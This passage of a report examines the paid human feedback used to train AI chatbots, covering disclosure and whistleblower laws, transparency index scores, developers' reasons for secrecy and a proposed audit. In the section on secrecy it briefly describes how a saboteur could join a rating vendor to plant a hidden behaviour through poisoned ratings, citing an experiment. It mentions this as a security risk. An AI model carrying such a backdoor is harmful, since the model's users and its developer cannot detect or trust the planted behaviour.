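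This could give the public a first hint that a developer bought feedback, but the developer can comply without revealing much. Anthropic's standard terms give it ownership of everything a supplier creates for it, so it could arguably name itself as the owner of Surge's ratings. The phrase "preference ratings" might be enough to describe the labels. The law doesn't require a developer to publish its raters' qualifications, how much time they had or the guidelines they followed.

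California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, apply to the largest developers and focus on the most severe risks. SB 53 requires these developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Harm to 200 patients, one at a time, from a chatbot's bad advice about medicines wouldn't qualify.

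California and New York would not have learned about the theft of Mercor's files through the incident reports their AI laws require. California's SB 53 treats unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a critical incident only if it leads to injury or death, and it has no equivalent rule for a vendor's rubrics or prompts. New York's law has a similar focus.

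### Can a rater safely report a bad guideline?

Much of what the public knows about bad feedback comes from raters who talked to journalists, often anonymously. Several laws protect people who report problems to officials, but they differ on whether they cover a vendor's raters.

| Law | Does it cover a vendor's rater? | What the rater could report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost never | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 |
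| New York's RAISE Act | No, it has no whistleblower rules | Nothing |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, including many independent contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, including independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers to the public and security flaws |
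| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, including the self-employed and people who work for suppliers | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 |

SB 53 protects only a developer's employees, and only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A rater who grades answers about methotrexate for Surge meets neither condition. A rater who tests whether a model will help build a weapon might meet the second, but would still need a court to find that the developer was also their employer. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors and subcontractors who worked on such risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

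California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct. A rater who qualified as an employee under the ABC test could perhaps use it against the vendor, but they would have to risk reporting before knowing whether a court would consider them an employee.

A freelance rater in New York may be better off. If she notices that people with no medical training are approving doses of methotrexate, she has to show only that she reasonably believes this is a substantial and specific danger to the public, not that it is illegal. She would normally have to try to alert the vendor before going to the state. The proposed federal law would extend similar protection nationwide and prevent a vendor from using an arbitration clause to keep her out of court.

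The EU directive protects the widest range of workers, but only when they report certain kinds of problem. It could protect a rater who reported that a developer had given the AI Office false documents, but it may not protect one who reported a foolish guideline for a general chatbot, since the guideline may not break any EU law. The protection is also hard to enforce across borders. If a vendor in Nairobi fired a Kenyan rater for reporting Google to the AI Office, the rater would struggle to get the job back through a European court.

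Confidentiality agreements make reporting harder, and a rater who doesn't know the client's name can't tell an official which developer to investigate. SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts to silence the employees it protects, but it doesn't cover a rater's agreement with a vendor. Under the EU directive, a person who reasonably believes a report is necessary to reveal a breach isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and can't waive that protection by contract.

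American raters have a narrower safeguard. A 2016 federal trade secrets law protects anyone, including a contractor, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect a rater who goes to a journalist, and it may not protect one who is sued for breach of contract or who reports a guideline that is dangerous but legal.

Even a rater with full legal protection may be unable to prove retaliation. A vendor can stop sending a freelancer tasks instead of firing them. Projects also disappear when clients leave, as Scale's raters found, so a lack of tasks is weak evidence of retaliation.

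Developers could let raters report problems to them directly. In its transparency hub, Anthropic (2025) describes three channels that its employees can use to raise safety concerns, one of them anonymous. The description doesn't mention vendors' raters. A link to such a channel on every task would take little work to add, and could have alerted Anthropic to Surge's list of websites before Business Insider learned of it.

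### What developers disclosed to the transparency index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded AI developers on how much they reveal. The December 2025 edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., Stanford CRFM), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. The average score fell to 41, from 58 a year earlier, although many of the questions were new and some were stricter. The share of companies contacted that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

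Three of the questions deal directly with bought feedback. A developer earns a point for each of the following:

- naming its five largest sources of new human-made data;
- publishing the instructions it gives those sources;
- disclosing what the workers earn, where they are and what protections they have.

These are among twelve questions on how developers acquire data. The average score on the twelve was 31%. IBM got all twelve points and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, got eleven. Google and Meta got four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney got none.

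A developer's score doesn't measure how good its feedback is. The researchers give a point for workers' conditions even to a company that admits it doesn't know them. This rewards honesty, but it also means a developer can score well on a question about its raters even if it has never asked about them. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because they could disclose information that wasn't yet public.

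Full answers would have exposed some of the known failures. If Google had published its instructions to GlobalLogic, outsiders could have seen the rule against skipping and objected to it. The same question would not have revealed Surge's list of websites, because it covers what the developer tells the vendor, and Surge reportedly wrote the list itself. It also would not cover a small project on medicines if its vendor wasn't among the developer's five largest sources.

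Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the index, covers Claude 4. Researchers compiled it from public documents, and Anthropic commented on the result. The report gives Anthropic a point for disclosing that it used "data-labeling services and paid contractors" alongside other sources, but none of the three points for feedback it bought. Anthropic confirmed that it used its own teams and a variety of vendors, but called further details proprietary. It had published rating instructions in earlier research, but the researchers couldn't tell whether raters still used them. They considered its wellbeing standards for crowd workers significant information about protections, but found nothing on pay.

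Another voluntary scheme produced even less information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a website where developers answer a standard set of questions, including one about how they source data annotation. Anthropic (2025) answered that question in April 2025 with one sentence referring readers to the training data section of its website.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons not to publish more. Anthropic told the index's researchers that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Anthropic's current rubrics would be as useful to a competitor as the files stolen from Mercor.

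Google gave a different reason, that disclosing how it acquires training data could help someone poison the data. A saboteur who knew which platform supplied Gemini's medical ratings could apply to work there and try to plant a hidden behaviour like the one Rando and Tramèr planted in their experiment. Publishing gold tasks would also make them useless for checking raters.

These arguments are strong for prompts, gold tasks and current rubrics, but much weaker for pay, time limits and the share of raters with a relevant degree. A saboteur gains little from learning that Google gives raters ten minutes per medical answer, and news outlets have already named many vendors' clients. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about security, noting that Google and Anthropic both described how they protect their models' weights from theft, apparently without making theft easier.

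IBM's perfect score on data acquisition shows that a company can answer every question on the subject and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may choose a supplier partly for its openness, and it estimates that its model cost only about $10 million to build. OpenAI would give away more by answering the same questions and would probably gain less, because most ChatGPT users would never read the answers.

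Companies could keep their rubrics secret from competitors and still have them checked. An auditor could read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a judgment on whether the feedback was sound, as accountants do when they audit a company's books.

### What an outside audit would have to inspect

A useful audit would cover both the vendor's files, which show how raters worked, and the developer's files, which show what the developer did with the ratings.

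| What the auditor would inspect | Who holds it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the guidelines, and who approved it | Both companies | Google's rule against skipping, or Surge's list of websites |
| Raters' identities and degrees, with a sample confirmed by universities | Vendor or recruiter | Unqualified raters, as on Scale's Bulba project |
| Time spent on each task, time limits and pay rules | Vendor | Raters who had to rush |
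| A sample of ratings, judged again by independent experts | Both companies | Careless or reversed ratings |
| Rejected ratings, raters' notes and the data that went into training | Developer | Whether the developer used ratings from people who had said they lacked expertise |
| Permission to use chats and uploaded files | Both companies | Unlawfully obtained material |

The auditor would also need to interview raters without their managers present, because some instructions, such as the advice to "ask Gemini", may never be written down.

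None of this has to be expensive. If an auditor had pharmacists recheck 2,000 medical ratings, at five minutes each and $100 an hour, and confirmed 100 raters' degrees at $100 each, the work would cost about $27,000, or roughly 1.3% of the price of a $2 million batch. Reviewing the guidelines and interviewing raters would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the $20 million cost of retraining a model.

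Nobody appears to have published an outside audit of the human feedback that a major developer bought for its chatbot. The closest audits examined public material, such as FutureHouse's check of Humanity's Last Exam and Rajan's tests of coding tasks. Google audits how its suppliers treat workers, and security audits of vendors don't cover whether ratings are right. On its hub, Anthropic names outside organisations that test its finished models, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and mentions an international certificate for how it manages AI. It says only that it has "inspection and control measures" for suppliers, under the heading of cybersecurity.

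Outsiders rarely see the training data. One of the index's questions is whether a third party has direct access to it. The published scores show that IBM earned that point and that Writer is the only other company that could have.

The AI Office could use its new power to appoint outside experts for an audit like this, but only to monitor compliance with the Act, which sets no standard for the ratings used to train a general chatbot. A developer could arrange the audit without waiting for the AI Office, by writing the auditor's access into its next contract with a vendor and opening its own records to the same auditor.
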